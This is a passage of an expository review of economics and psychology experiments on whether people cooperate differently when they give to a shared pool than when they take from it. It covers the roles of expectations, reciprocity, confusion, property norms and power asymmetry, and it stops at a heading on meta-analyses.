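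Here are five rows from the tables of two invented players:

| Average contribution of the other three | Ana contributes | Ben contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 15 | 12 | 0 |
| 20 | 16 | 0 |

Suppose Ana's table is the same in both frames, once her withdrawals are converted into tokens left in the pool. She expects the others to contribute 15 tokens on average in the giving version but to leave 5 in the taking version. She will contribute 12 tokens in the first and leave 4 in the second. Her cooperation rate drops from 60 to 20 percent, although she is equally willing to reciprocate in both. If she expected nothing from the others, she would contribute nothing, and her choice would look the same as Ben's.

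To measure expectations, the researchers also have participants play an ordinary game and pay them for accurately guessing the others' average contribution. A player's guess and her table together predict how much she will contribute, and the researchers can compare this prediction with her actual contribution.

They also sort the tables into types. A player is a conditional cooperator if their contributions rise with the others' average, either without ever falling or with a positive rank correlation that is significant at the 1 percent level. A free rider contributes nothing in every row, or always withdraws the maximum. The rest form a mixed group that includes people who contribute the same positive amount whatever others do and people who contribute less when others contribute more.

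### Less reciprocity when people take

In their 2017 study, Gächter and colleagues had 876 students in Nottingham fill in such tables. Each student saw only the giving or only the taking version, then played one of four games in that version: a single round (288 people), 27 rounds in groups that changed every round (256), 27 rounds in fixed groups (160), or 27 rounds in fixed groups whose members could punish each other (172). Nobody knew in advance how many rounds there would be.

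Among the 704 students in the three games without punishment, 64 percent were conditional cooperators in the giving version and 42 percent in the taking version, where free riders were more common. The same pattern appeared among the students in the punishment game and in two samples that Gächter and colleagues added in 2022. One came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labor market, and the other consisted of Nottingham students who first answered paid questions about the incentives.

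| Sample | Conditional cooperators (giving, taking) | Free riders (giving, taking) |
|---|---|---|
| 704 students | 64%, 42% | 17%, 28% |
| 172 students, punishment game | 57%, 33% | 18%, 35% |
| 703 US online workers | 80%, 67% | 8%, 17% |
| 696 students, questions first | 51%, 34% | 27%, 39% |

The types are fairly stable. When 119 of the students repeated the exercise about four months later, 66 percent of those in the giving version and 59 percent of those in the taking version stayed in the same type, compared with the 46 and 35 percent that would be expected by chance. Many students did change type, but the difference between the frames was present both times.

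Students also cooperated more when giving in the games without punishment. The pool could hold at most 80 tokens, and the table shows its average size after everyone had contributed or withdrawn:

| Game | Pool when giving | Pool when taking | Cooperation gap | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single round | 32.6 | 23.8 | +11 points | 0.014 |
| Changing groups, round 1 | 29.5 | 22.7 | +9 points | 0.059 |
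| Changing groups, all rounds | 8.2 | 7.0 | +2 points | 0.50 |
| Fixed groups, round 1 | 41.3 | 27.7 | +17 points | 0.005 |
| Fixed groups, all rounds | 16.9 | 10.6 | +8 points | 0.035 |
| Fixed groups with punishment, round 1 | 37.1 | 42.4 | −7 points | 0.20 |
| Fixed groups with punishment, all rounds | 44.1 | 43.1 | +1 point | 0.90 |

In the single round, 23 percent of the taking groups left less than a tenth of the tokens in the pool, while none of the giving groups ended up that low. The online workers also played a single round, and their cooperation rate was 52 percent when giving and 39 percent when taking.

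The gap between the giving and taking versions nearly disappeared in changing groups because cooperation collapsed in both. It persisted in fixed groups, where even a selfish player has a reason to reciprocate because being generous now may keep her partners generous later. Keeping groups fixed raised the average pool from 8.2 to 16.9 tokens when people gave, but by only 3.6 tokens when they took, an increase that was not significant.

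The repeated games also show reciprocity in people's choices, independently of their tables. Gächter and colleagues estimate that when the other members' average had been one token higher in the previous round, players in changing groups contributed 0.43 tokens more when giving and left 0.17 more when taking. In fixed groups, they contributed 0.64 tokens more and left 0.42 more. Even people classified as free riders from their tables responded to fixed partners, by about 0.29 tokens in both versions, presumably because it paid to do so.

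Students' tables and expectations together predicted their behavior reasonably well. In the single round, the predicted contribution was within two tokens of the actual one in 62 percent of cases when giving and 63 percent when taking. Because the method worked about equally well in both frames, the researchers used the tables and expectations to simulate 1,000 further experiments. Each had 60 people per version, the median size of earlier studies.

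Cooperation was lower in the taking version in 70 percent of the simulated experiments. The taking pool was on average 91 percent as large as the giving pool, and between 76 and 103 percent as large in the middle half of the experiments. Even if people everywhere resembled these students, nearly a third of experiments this size would fail to find more cooperation in the giving version. This explains much of the contradiction among results from other laboratories.

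### Restraint seems less kind than giving

Gächter and colleagues tested whether people reciprocate less when taking because leaving tokens in the pool seems less kind than contributing them. They described one version of the game to each of 185 students and 401 online workers who had not played it, and asked how kind it would be if the other three group members contributed, or left in the pool, an average of 0, 10 or 20 tokens. Participants answered on a scale from −100 (very unkind) to +100 (very kind).

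Participants in both samples rated contributing 10 or 20 tokens as kinder than leaving the same amount in the pool, although the difference for 20 tokens was borderline among online workers (p = 0.062). They rated contributing nothing as less kind than withdrawing everything. Kindness ratings therefore rose more steeply with cooperation in the giving version, as contributions did in the tables. In 2011, Cubitt, Drouvelis and other researchers had similarly found that people judged failing to contribute as morally worse than withdrawing everything.

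Guilt does not follow this pattern. In two surveys, people did not report more guilt over free riding on others' contributions than over free riding on their restraint. The difference seems to lie more in how people judge others than in how they expect to feel about themselves.

These judgments are hard to explain with standard theories of social preferences. A person who dislikes inequality should fill in the same table in both versions, because the payoffs are the same. Most theories of reciprocity also predict this, since they define kindness by comparing what someone gives with what she could have given, and that comparison doesn't depend on where the tokens start.

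Revealed altruism, a theory by Cox, Friedman and Sadiraj, does predict a difference. It assumes that a generous act prompts a stronger response if it changes the status quo than if it merely preserves it. Contributing to an empty pool changes the status quo, whereas leaving a full pool untouched preserves it. But the theory doesn't fully explain the ratings. If it is extended to perceptions of kindness, it also implies that contributing nothing should seem kinder than withdrawing everything, yet people rated contributing nothing as less kind.

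### Punishment works in the opposite direction

For their fourth game, Gächter and colleagues expected that if people react less strongly to what others do when the game involves taking, they should also punish less. After each round, players saw what every member of their group had done and could assign up to five punishment points to each of the others. Each point cost the punisher one unit and the target three.

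Players punished more heavily when taking, but not significantly more often. For each token by which someone cooperated less than the punisher, the punisher assigned 0.117 points in the taking version and 0.072 in the giving version. Someone who cooperated by 10 tokens less than another player could therefore expect to lose about 3.5 units from that player's punishment when taking and 2.2 when giving. Players punished somebody in about eight of the 27 rounds when taking and seven when giving, and the two distributions did not differ significantly.

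Punishment was also more effective in the taking version. Among players who had cooperated less than the rest of their group, each punishment point received raised cooperation in the next round by about 1.2 tokens, compared with 0.6 in the giving version. Over the whole game, the gap in cooperation between the two versions disappeared. Punishment made the average pool four times as large when people took and two and a half times as large when they gave.

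This result doesn't fit the kindness ratings, in which contributing nothing was the less kind act. Gächter and his coauthors suggest that people punish more in the taking version to make up for weaker voluntary cooperation. It's also possible that a player who takes the maximum from a pool that others have left alone has visibly broken an arrangement, and people might punish her to restore it, even if they don't think her especially unkind. The experiment didn't test either idea, and it included only 21 taking groups and 22 giving groups.

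Another experiment on emotional responses and punishment (Cubitt, Drouvelis and Gächter, 2011) found no significant difference in cooperation between giving and taking. Given the simulations, this result is unsurprising even if the frame does matter.

### Expectations about other players

Dufwenberg and colleagues work out how a frame can influence players through their beliefs when they are motivated by guilt or reciprocity. Their game has three players with 20 tokens each. Every token in the pool pays each player half a token, so a player who contributes a token loses half a token overall.

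The guilt model applies to a player like the divider in their $1,000 thought experiment. Let a be her contribution and c the average amount she thinks the other two expect from her. Her utility is

money earned − γ × max(0, c − a)

where γ measures how much guilt she feels for each missing token. If γ is above ½, the guilt outweighs the cost of contributing, so she contributes exactly c. If it is below ½, she contributes nothing. Her choice depends on what economists call a second-order belief, a belief about what other people believe.

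A reciprocal player instead responds to how kind she expects the others to be. If she expects them to contribute b₁ and b₂ tokens, her utility is

money earned + Y × (a − 10) × (b₁ + b₂ − 20)

where Y measures how much she cares about reciprocity. Ten tokens is the midpoint between the least and the most that anyone can contribute, so the theory counts anything above it as kind. Suppose Y is 0.1. If she expects 13 tokens from each of the others, every token she contributes is worth 0.6 to her and costs 0.5, so she contributes all 20. If she expects 12 from each, a token is worth only 0.4 and she contributes nothing. A small change in expectations can therefore turn full cooperation into none, even though the player's preferences stay the same.

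The researchers tested these ideas with 255 people in Bonn, nearly all of them students. Each person made a single choice in a giving or a taking version, which the researchers labelled either "the experiment" or "the community experiment" in the instructions. Afterwards, players guessed how much their two partners had contributed and what those partners had guessed. They earned €20 for each guess that was exactly right.

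| Average, in tokens | Giving | Taking | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from each partner | 7.5 | 4.8 | 0.0001 |
| Thought partners expected from others | 8.1 | 5.3 | <0.0001 |
| Contributed or left in the pool | 5.2 | 3.8 | 0.065 |

The frame changed expectations about twice as much as it changed behavior, and the 7-percentage-point gap in behavior was borderline significant. Contrary to what the well-known "Community Game" result would suggest, people contributed less when the task was labeled a "community experiment" (an average of 3.5 tokens) than when the label was neutral (5.2 tokens, p = 0.061). Their expectations of others were also lower with the community label, at 5.3 tokens instead of 6.6.

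Contributions were positively correlated with beliefs, and Dufwenberg and colleagues concluded that the results were consistent with both guilt aversion and reciprocity. But the guilt test excluded people who contributed nothing even though they believed others expected something from them. These people made up 28 to 32 percent of each condition. The theory allows for them, since they may feel little guilt, but excluding them makes a positive correlation easier to find.

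If expectations matter, the frame should have less effect when a player has nobody else's behavior to predict. *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game* (Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz, 2019) compared a prisoner's dilemma with a dictator game, in which only one player chooses, with participants from the same pool in Cologne. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each had 100 tokens. In the giving frame, each player chose how much to transfer to the other, and the experimenters doubled the transfer. In the taking frame, each player chose how much of the other's endowment to take, and the experimenters doubled whatever the player left. In both frames, two full cooperators earned 200 tokens each and two full defectors earned 100 each. The instructions avoided the words "give" and "take".

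Cooperation among the 106 players was more than twice as high in the giving frame as in the taking frame (p < 0.001), and players also expected more cooperation in the giving frame. This result counts against the idea that reluctance to harm others protects cooperation in taking games. In the taking frame, the tokens were in another person's account, so players could hardly see themselves as collecting their own share, yet they took more tokens than they kept in the giving frame.

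In the dictator game, one player decides how to divide the tokens and the other must accept. Ninety-six dictators each divided 200 tokens, and the experimenters again doubled whatever went to the other person. The frame had no significant effect on how much the dictators gave up (p = 0.70) or on what either player expected. Goerg and colleagues conclude that framing matters more in strategic situations. With so few dictators, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Studies that used loaded words such as "steal" and "donate" have also found large effects in similar games.

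The comparison counts most strongly against warm glow, the explanation Andreoni proposed for his results. If giving felt better than not taking, dictators should have been more generous in the giving frame. But the comparison can't show that beliefs are the cause. Dictators also have no action by another person to reciprocate, and their incentives are hard to misunderstand, so explanations based on reciprocity or confusion would predict the same contrast.

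The correlation between beliefs and choices does not settle the matter either. Goerg and colleagues acknowledge that it could come from a false consensus effect, in which people assume that others behave as they do. In both Bonn and Cologne, players stated their beliefs after choosing. A player who had just taken everything might guess that others had done the same, either because she had chosen it herself or because the guess made her choice look better. Asking for beliefs first would have avoided this problem but might have influenced the choices.

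### Misunderstanding the incentives

A rising schedule in the strategy method can also come from a mistake. Suppose a player cares only about money but thinks she earns more by contributing 20 tokens when the others contribute 20. She will fill in her table like a conditional cooperator, and the researchers will count her as one. If the giving version causes more of these mistakes, it will appear to produce more reciprocity.

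In *Framing and Misperception in Public Good Experiments*, Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström (2017) measured conditional cooperation in a representative sample of 2,042 Danes and then asked them paid questions about the incentives. In the giving version, 51 percent of people misperceived the incentives in some way, compared with 41 percent in the taking version. The frame had a significant effect on cooperation preferences in the full sample, but not after the researchers excluded people who had made mistakes.

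In 2022, Gächter and colleagues put the questions before the strategy method instead. Their 696 students first had to answer ten standard control questions correctly, and then answered eight more for 10 pence each. Four of these were about the payoffs in particular situations, and four were about what someone should do to earn the most for herself or for the group.

These students understood the game better than the Danish sample, but they too made more mistakes in the giving version. In that version, 37 percent got at least one question about goals wrong, compared with 29 percent in the taking version. The most important mistake, made by 13 percent when giving and 5 percent when taking, was believing that a selfish person should contribute more when others do. One in five of the students whom the strategy method classified as conditional cooperators in the giving version held this belief.

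Removing people who made mistakes reduced the difference between the frames but didn't eliminate it:

| Who remains | Conditional cooperators when giving | When taking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (696) | 51% | 34% | 17 points |
| No mistakes about payoffs (572) | 49% | 34% | 15 points |
| No belief that matching others pays (632) | 46% | 34% | 12 points |
| No mistakes about goals (463) | 45% | 35% | 10 points |

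All four differences are significant, though the last only narrowly (p = 0.042). The kindness ratings of 200 students who had played the game also differed by frame in much the same way after the researchers excluded students who made mistakes.

In both studies, then, confusion enlarged the gap, but the results differ on whether any gap remains without it. A loss of statistical power probably does not fully explain this difference, because roughly 1,100 Danes would have remained after the exclusions, more than twice as many people as in the strictest comparison in Nottingham. Gächter and his coauthors point to differences in the populations and in when participants answered the questions.

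People questioned after the game may have understood it but answered in line with what they had just done, while those questioned beforehand may learn about the game from the questions or think more about money. The Nottingham students who answered the extra questions first were more selfish than the 2017 students, with 10 to 11 percentage points more free riders in each version.

Both studies are also weakened by excluding people who made mistakes. When one frame causes more mistakes, the two groups that remain are no longer randomly assigned. In the giving version, the exclusions fall most heavily on conditional cooperators. Some of these people may have misunderstood the incentives and also been willing to reciprocate. If so, removing them makes the remaining gap too small.

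### Weighing the three explanations

In the strategy method, each row of the table fixes others' contributions, so people don't have to guess them. People still responded less to others' contributions when taking than when giving, so expectations can't be the complete explanation. But this difference in willingness to reciprocate explains little of the gap between giving and taking in a single round.

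Gächter and colleagues fitted a straight line to the tables of their 704 students. In the giving version, the average student contributed about 1.3 tokens if the others contributed nothing, plus 0.51 for each token in the others' average. In the taking version, the line starts higher, at 3.1 tokens, but rises by only 0.33. In the single-round game, students expected others to contribute an average of 9.6 tokens when giving and to leave 7.8 when taking. Combining each line with each expectation gives four predicted levels of cooperation:

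| | Giving schedule | Taking schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting 9.6 tokens from others | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| Expecting 7.8 tokens from others | 5.2 | 5.6 |

Changing the schedule while holding expectations fixed makes a very small difference, in favor of taking. Changing expectations while holding the schedule fixed lowers cooperation by 0.6 to 0.9 tokens. By this rough calculation, expectations matter more than willingness to reciprocate.

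Together, the two account for only about 0.5 of the 2.2-token difference in the students' actual cooperation. The rest may depend on which people hold which expectations, which averages don't show. If those who reciprocate most are also the most optimistic about others, they will contribute far more than the average line suggests. The simulations left out any such link because they combined one student's table with another's expectation. They too produced a smaller gap than the laboratory did, about 9 percent of the pool instead of 27.

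Expectations and reciprocity are also hard to separate in principle. A player who realizes that restraint will earn her less goodwill has good reason to expect less restraint from others, so her pessimism would be a consequence of weaker reciprocity. The tables don't hold second-order beliefs constant either. A player might fill in the row for 15 tokens differently in the two versions because she thinks the others expect her to match a contribution but not restraint.

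Confusion seems to be part of the cause. In Nottingham it accounted for up to 7 of the 17 percentage points between the two versions' shares of conditional cooperators, and in Denmark perhaps for more. It may also distort the taking schedule. When the 2017 tables were sorted a second way, 13 percent of students in the taking version and 7 percent in the giving version left or contributed middling amounts whatever the others did. These students help to explain why the taking line starts higher. Some may have been generous, but others may have lost track of what their entries meant, since in the 2022 experiment the people who fitted neither main type made the most mistakes when taking.

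The two lines cross at about 10 tokens, so the same schedules can produce more cooperation in either version, depending on what people expect from each other. Predicted cooperation would be about 5 percentage points higher in taking if people expected 4 tokens from each other in both versions, and about 5 points higher in giving if they expected 16. Laboratories could therefore report opposite effects of the same frame even if their participants differed only in how much they trusted one another.

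## Experiments from psychology and resource economics

Psychologists have often found that people cooperate more when they take from a shared resource than when they give to one, the opposite of the usual result in economics. Molenmaker, Lelieveld and colleagues (2022), in *Applying a logic of appropriateness to understand behavioral differences*, describe this as the general pattern in psychology, although most of the early psychological studies in Andreoni's survey showed no significant difference.

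In an early experiment, Brewer and Kramer (1986) had 88 undergraduates make decisions about a shared pool, presented either as a public good to contribute to or as a commons to take from. The two versions offered the same possible outcomes, but students kept more for themselves when the task was a public good. In that version, students in large groups kept more than students in small ones, while group size made no difference in the commons version. Brewer and Kramer also varied whether students saw themselves as individuals or as members of a collective. As the pool ran down, this had opposite effects on large groups in the two versions.

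### Gains and losses

The first explanation psychologists tried came from Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, according to which people mind losing an amount more than they enjoy gaining the same amount. *Factors Influencing Cooperation in Commons Dilemmas* (Kopelman, Weber and Messick, 2002) describes how researchers applied the theory to social dilemmas. Someone who contributes to a public good loses money she already has, whereas someone who holds back from harvesting a common pool only gains less.

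In the four-player game, each token in the pool pays every player 0.4. If a player counts losses double, contributing a token feels like −2 + 0.4 = −1.6, while leaving a token she never held in the pool feels like −1 + 0.4 = −0.6. She should therefore cooperate more in the taking version of the game, as Brewer and Kramer's students did.

The calculation depends on what the player treats as her starting point. If she thinks of 20 of the 80 tokens in the pool as already hers, leaving them there is a loss too, and the difference disappears. Kopelman and colleagues point out that social dilemmas have many possible reference points, and that early studies were often unclear about which part of the theory they used.

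Prospect theory also holds that people avoid risk when they stand to gain and accept it when they stand to lose. If heavy harvesting might ruin a resource, people who see their harvest as a gain should take less. But if contributions are wasted unless the group reaches a threshold, contributing is risky, and people who see themselves as facing losses should contribute more. The theory can therefore predict more cooperation in either giving or taking.

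A 1998 experiment by Sonnemans and other researchers is also hard to explain by loss aversion. At first, people cooperated equally whether that meant paying to create a public good or refraining from taking. Cooperation became higher in the giving version than in the taking version only as they gained experience. This suggests that they were learning from each other's choices, since loss aversion should have affected them from the start.

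In 1997, De Dreu and McCusker wrote the payoffs of a two-person prisoner's dilemma as either gains or losses. They reasoned that people weigh the outcomes they care about more heavily when those outcomes are losses. Losses should therefore give cooperators, who care about the pair's total, more reason to cooperate, and give individualists, who care about their own payoff, more reason to defect. In three experiments, cooperators did cooperate more when the payoffs were losses, while individualists and competitors tended to cooperate less.

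This result resembles what Kotani and colleagues found in Yokohama, where cooperators cooperated more when taking and individualists cooperated more when giving. But the two results match only if taking counts as the loss version, whereas giving was the loss in the explanation of Brewer and Kramer's result.

### Give, keep, take or leave

A researcher can ask about either side of the same division. A housemate with $20 who gives $15 to the shared fund keeps $5, and a neighbor who takes $5 from a full fund leaves $15. This produces four versions of one decision:

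| | Question about the private part | Question about the shared part |
|---|---|---|
| Money starts with each person | How much will you keep? | How much will you give? |
| Money starts in the pool | How much will you take? | How much will you leave? |

In most public goods experiments, people decide how much to give, while in most resource experiments they decide how much to take. Comparing the two can't isolate the effect of framing, because the type of dilemma changes as well.

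Whether people give or take matters when they have unequal means. Van Dijk and Wilke (1995), in *Coordination rules in asymmetric social dilemmas*, put people in groups of four. To earn a bonus, a group had to give more than 120 points in total in the public good version, or leave more than 120 points in a common source in the resource version. Two members could give or take twice as many points as the other two. Those who gave tended to do so in proportion to what they had, whereas those who took tended to even out everyone's final amounts.

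Suppose two members have 60 points each, two have 30, and the group needs 120. If everyone gives two thirds, the richer members give 40 and keep 20, while the poorer ones give 20 and keep 10. For everyone to end up with the same amount, 15 points, the richer members must give 45 and the poorer ones 15. Both plans reach the target, and the payoffs don't favor one over the other. A similar difference arose when members had equal points but unequal shares of the bonus.

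Van Dijk and Wilke (2000), in *Decision-induced focusing in social dilemmas*, attributed the difference to which decision people were asked to make. People paid less attention to the final distribution when deciding how much to give than when deciding how much to keep, and less when deciding how much to leave than when deciding how much to take. The richer member in the example might therefore give 40 if asked how much she will give, but keep 15, and so give 45, if asked how much she will keep.

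When everyone has the same endowment, proportional and equal divisions are identical. Molenmaker and colleagues note that changing the question made no difference to behavior in this case. The effect therefore can't explain the conflicting results from ordinary public goods games, where endowments are equal.

### Taking what belongs to the group

Molenmaker and colleagues used the four versions to test whether the starting place matters by itself. At Leiden University, students in groups of four played 15 giving games and 15 taking games with identical payoffs. Each point in the pool earned every member half a point. In the first experiment, 84 students decided how much to give and how much to take. In the second, 240 students decided either how much to give or how much to keep, and either how much to take or how much to leave, with all four combinations covered.

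| Experiment | Cooperation when points start with the players | When points start in the pool | Cooperation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 students | 58.3% | 67.6% | −9.3 points |
| 240 students | 46.6% | 64.6% | −18.0 points |

Asking students about the shared part instead of the private part raised cooperation by only about one point, which was not significant. In the last five games, which each student played in both versions, the increase was about four points and was significant.

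The researchers attribute the gap to norms about property. They argue that taking what belongs to the group seems less appropriate than failing to give what is one's own. To test this, they asked the students how they would respond to each choice another member could make. Some students could spend one point to deduct three from that member, and others could spend one to add three.

In the first experiment, students chose to punish in 34.8 percent of cases when the game involved taking and 25.6 percent when it involved giving. They chose to reward in 24.1 percent of cases in the taking game and 34.4 percent in the giving game. The second experiment showed the same pattern, with smaller differences.

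These judgments largely agree with those in Nottingham, where people rated contributing as kinder than restraint and punished selfish players more heavily in the taking version. Yet the Nottingham students cooperated more in the giving version, so students in the two places seem to have behaved differently despite judging others similarly.

One possible reason is that the Leiden students played both versions, so they could compare them and apply a different standard to each. Each student began with ten games of one version. An analysis of only those games found a gap in cooperation in the second experiment but not the first, and no differences in punishment or reward in either. The sharp contrast between the norms may therefore depend on playing both versions.

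The students also knew that punishment or reward would follow. In Nottingham, the game with punishment was the only one in which people cooperated more on average in the first round when taking than when giving. But fear of punishment can't fully explain the Leiden result, because the gap in the second experiment was 20 points among students who could only reward each other and 16 points among those who could punish.

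### Do different motives drive giving and taking?

Haesevoets, Van Hiel and colleagues (2019), in *An exploration of the motivational basis of take-some and give-some games*, ran two experiments to test whether giving appeals to generosity and taking to greed. If so, generous motives should predict choices better in giving games, and selfish motives better in taking games.

In the first study, 178 Belgian students played eight taking games and then eight giving games with matching payoffs, in groups of four and without feedback. Each student could take or give up to 20 or 40 tokens, and the experimenters multiplied the pool by between 1.5 and 3 before dividing it equally. The students left 68 percent of the tokens they could have taken and gave 52 percent of the tokens they held, a cooperation gap of −16 points.

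The gap shrank as cooperation became more productive, because giving responded more strongly to the benefits for the group. With a multiplier of 1.5, the students left 61.3 percent and gave 39.9 percent. With a multiplier of 3, they left 71.4 percent and gave 61.7 percent. But everyone played the taking games first, so some of the overall gap may have arisen because the students became less generous as the session went on.

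A week later, the students filled in questionnaires about traits such as fairness, altruism, greed and competitiveness. Selfish traits correlated at −0.27 with cooperation when taking and −0.17 when giving. For prosocial traits, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.20. The differences between taking and giving are in the predicted direction, but they are small enough to be due to chance.

For the second experiment, Haesevoets and colleagues recruited 247 adults in Britain and the United States and randomized the order of the games. They excluded 18 people who failed questions about the instructions, which left 229. Participants again gave and took in groups of four, with up to 40 chips each and a multiplier of 2.5. They also played two games in which they alone decided how to divide 100 chips with one other person. In the dictator game, the participant started with the chips and could give some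 away. In the "bandit game", the other person started with them and the participant could take some. Both two-person games allowed the same final divisions, but they were not social dilemmas, because a transfer only moved chips from one person to the other.

People cooperated more when taking than when giving in both pairs of games. In groups of four, they left 28.2 chips and gave 26.5, a gap of 4 percentage points. When playing with one other person, they left 49.1 chips and gave 41.1. The choice slider started at zero, which meant full cooperation in the taking games and complete selfishness in the giving games. This starting position acted as a default and could account for the small gap in groups of four.

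After each game, participants rated how much various motives had influenced their decision. The table shows how closely those ratings correlated with cooperation:

| Game | Selfish motives | Prosocial motives |
|---|---|---|
| Taking, groups of four | −0.38 | 0.41 |
| Giving, groups of four | −0.27 | 0.45 |
| Taking from one person | −0.71 | 0.29 |
| Giving to one person | −0.63 | 0.67 |

Only the prosocial correlations in the two-person games differed significantly. Haesevoets and colleagues suggest that expectations about the other players obscure such differences in larger groups.

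The difference between the two-person games is partly due to measurement. In the bandit game, the questions about altruism and two of those about concern for others did not group with the other prosocial questions, so the researchers dropped them. The bandit game's correlation of 0.29 therefore covers a narrower set of motives than the other game's 0.67. With motive scores combined across both games, the correlations were still clearly different, at 0.34 and 0.62. But people described their motives after choosing, and someone who has just given away half her money may find it easier to call herself altruistic than someone who has just taken half of another person's.

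### Breaking a rule about giving or taking

Taxes and welfare benefits come with rules about how much people must pay or may claim. In the winter of 2020–21, researchers in Germany added such a rule to a one-shot game for communities of 100, played by 202 online workers. Players were supposed to finish with 1,000 points in their personal account. In the giving version, they started with 1,200 to 2,000 points, and the community account was empty. In the taking version, they started with 0 to 800 points, and the community account held 120,000. At the end, the community account was divided equally among everyone who had at least 1,000 points in their personal account.

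In the giving version, 33 percent of players broke the rule by keeping too much, while 50 percent broke it in the taking version by taking too much (one-sided p = 0.007). Rule breakers exceeded their limits by similar amounts, 386 points when giving and 426 when taking.

The payoffs match if nobody takes more than 1,200 points. Someone who starts with 2,000 points and gives 1,000 is in the same position as someone who starts with 800 and takes 200. But the instructions didn't mention the limit, and players learned of it only if they entered a larger number. Taking may therefore have seemed to offer greater opportunities than giving, although only three people in each version entered more than 1,200.

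This pairing may also help explain a result that puzzled the researchers. In the taking version, 80 percent of people who started with 800 points broke the rule, compared with 21 percent of those who started with nothing, even though the first group needed fewer points. Under the hidden limit, someone who started with 800 points could finish 1,000 above the target, while someone who started with nothing could finish only 200 above it. But players didn't know the limit, and in the giving version those with more to gain were no more likely to break the rule.

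The game was not a social dilemma in Dawes's sense. The community account had no multiplier, so the group's total was 160,000 points whether or not people followed the rule. Following it only made earnings equal. The experiment therefore provides evidence about honesty and fair shares, but only indirect evidence about cooperation.

Confusion may also have contributed. The rule was to finish with exactly 1,000 points, which 47 percent of players did when giving but only 25 percent when taking. About a fifth of the giving players and a quarter of the taking players finished below 1,000 and so lost their share of the community account. The researchers called this behavior altruistic but acknowledged that they did not know the players' reasons. Some may have misread the rule, and if more people did so when taking, some of the apparent cheating would have been a mistake.

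### Resources with falling returns

Psychologists often use "commons dilemma" for a linear game in which tokens start in a pool. Resource economists usually mean a game in which extraction lowers the return on everything that anyone extracts. Isaksen and Brekke used such a game with students in Oslo. Each of four players divided 60 tokens between two accounts. A token in account A earned its owner 40 units. A token in account B, which represents extraction, earned its owner 240 units minus the number of tokens that the whole group had put there. If player i puts xᵢ tokens in B, and the group's total in B is X, she earns

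πᵢ = 40(60 − xᵢ) + (240 − X)xᵢ

The group does best when each player puts 25 tokens in B and earns 4,900 units. Selfish players each end up putting in 40 tokens and earning 4,000 units. As in other common-pool games, the less the others extract, the more a selfish player gains by extracting.

The game also differs from a linear public goods game, where a contributed token pays everyone the same amount. In this game, the players who hold back least benefit most from others' restraint. When a player moves one token from B to A, every token that others still have in B earns one unit more, so someone with 60 tokens in B gains 60 units and someone with 10 gains 10.

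Economists call this feature rivalry. According to Isaksen and Brekke, Apesteguia and Maier-Rigaud showed in 2006 that a public goods game cannot represent it. A common-pool game with rivalry is therefore not payoff-equivalent to a public goods game. If people cooperate less in the common-pool game, the difference could come from how the game is described, from falling returns or from players knowing that those who take the most will profit most.

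Isaksen and Brekke reworded each game without changing its payoffs. In the positive version of the common-pool game, players read that each token in B would earn one unit for every token the group had in A. In the negative version, they read that it would earn 240 units minus one for every token the group had in B. The group had 240 tokens altogether, so both rules gave the same result. The tokens always started with the players, and the versions differed only in whether the instructions emphasized benefit or harm.

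They did the same with a linear public goods game and with a nonlinear one in which returns fell but everyone shared the benefits equally. In all, 312 students each played one version for ten rounds in fixed groups. To compare the games, they set the selfish outcome at 0 percent and the best outcome for the group at 100 percent.

| Game | Groups | Positive wording | Negative wording | Difference in tokens, out of 60 |
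|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear public goods | 27 | 46% | 26% | 12.3 |
| Nonlinear public goods | 12 | 21% | 18% | 0.9 |
| Common pool | 39 | −3% | −13% | 1.5 |

The difference was significant only in the linear game (p = 0.002). In the common-pool game, it appeared only from the fourth round. One test there gave p = 0.049, but another that allowed for group members' influence on each other gave p = 0.123. Under both wordings, players in the common-pool game were slightly less cooperative on average than purely selfish players would be.

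The evidence against an effect of wording is stronger in tokens than in percentages. In percentages, the 95 percent interval runs from about −24 to +30 points for the nonlinear game and from −3 to +23 for the common-pool game. Both intervals include the 20-point effect found in the linear game. In tokens, the upper limits are about 9 and 3.5, well below the linear game's 12. The wording clearly moved fewer tokens in the common-pool game than in the linear game, but the gap between the selfish outcome and the group's best outcome was also smaller.

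Isaksen and Brekke argue that the pattern casts doubt on Andreoni's explanation, because warm glow should raise cooperation in all three games. They favor an explanation based on players' beliefs about each other. In the linear game, people who want to match others can settle on high or low cooperation, and positive wording may help them expect high cooperation. When returns fall, a player who expects others to cooperate also has more to gain by exploiting them, so the wording has less influence.

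Warm glow can explain more of the pattern than this argument implies, because the same glow can have a large effect in the linear game and a small one in the common-pool game. Suppose positive wording adds a glow worth 30 units to each token in A, and negative wording adds nothing. In the linear game, a player loses 20 units by contributing a token, so the glow leads a selfish player to contribute all 60 tokens instead of none. In the common-pool game, it raises the selfish outcome only from 20 to 26 tokens in A, because extraction becomes more profitable as others hold back.

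Willinger and Ziegelmeyer had earlier found Andreoni's wording effect in a nonlinear public goods game, so nonlinearity alone doesn't remove it. In their game, the returns on private tokens varied, and contributions by others did not weaken a player's reason to contribute. The result is therefore consistent with both explanations.

### When one player has more power

In the games described so far, players usually choose at the same time and have the same options. Real commons are often less equal. A farmer at the head of an irrigation canal can take water before it reaches anyone else, and a government can decide how to use a common fund after seeing what everyone has paid.

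*Provision versus Appropriation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Social Dilemmas* (Cox, Ostrom and colleagues, 2013) compares payoff-equivalent giving and taking games in which players had equal or unequal power. Efficiency, the share of possible group earnings that players achieved, was similar in the two types of game when power was equal, but lower in the taking games when power was unequal.

In a later working paper, three of these researchers (Cox, Sadiraj and Walker, 2022) studied repeated linear public goods games, comparing giving and taking under equal and unequal power. Unequal power reduced players' allocations to the public good, and the reduction was larger in the taking game. The published version, *Power Asymmetry in Repeated Play of Provision and Appropriation Games* (2024), also reports that first movers earned less than the second mover in the taking game but not in the giving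 game. Players also allocated more when others did.

A selfish second mover has the same incentive to exploit the others in both games, since the payoffs are the same. The theory of revealed altruism holds that people respond more strongly to generosity when it changes the status quo. It suggests that she might exploit the others more readily in the taking game, where first movers who leave a full pool alone have only preserved the status quo. When players have equal power, they can protect themselves by taking more in the next round. That threat is weaker against someone who always sees the others' choices before making her own.

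## What meta-analyses find

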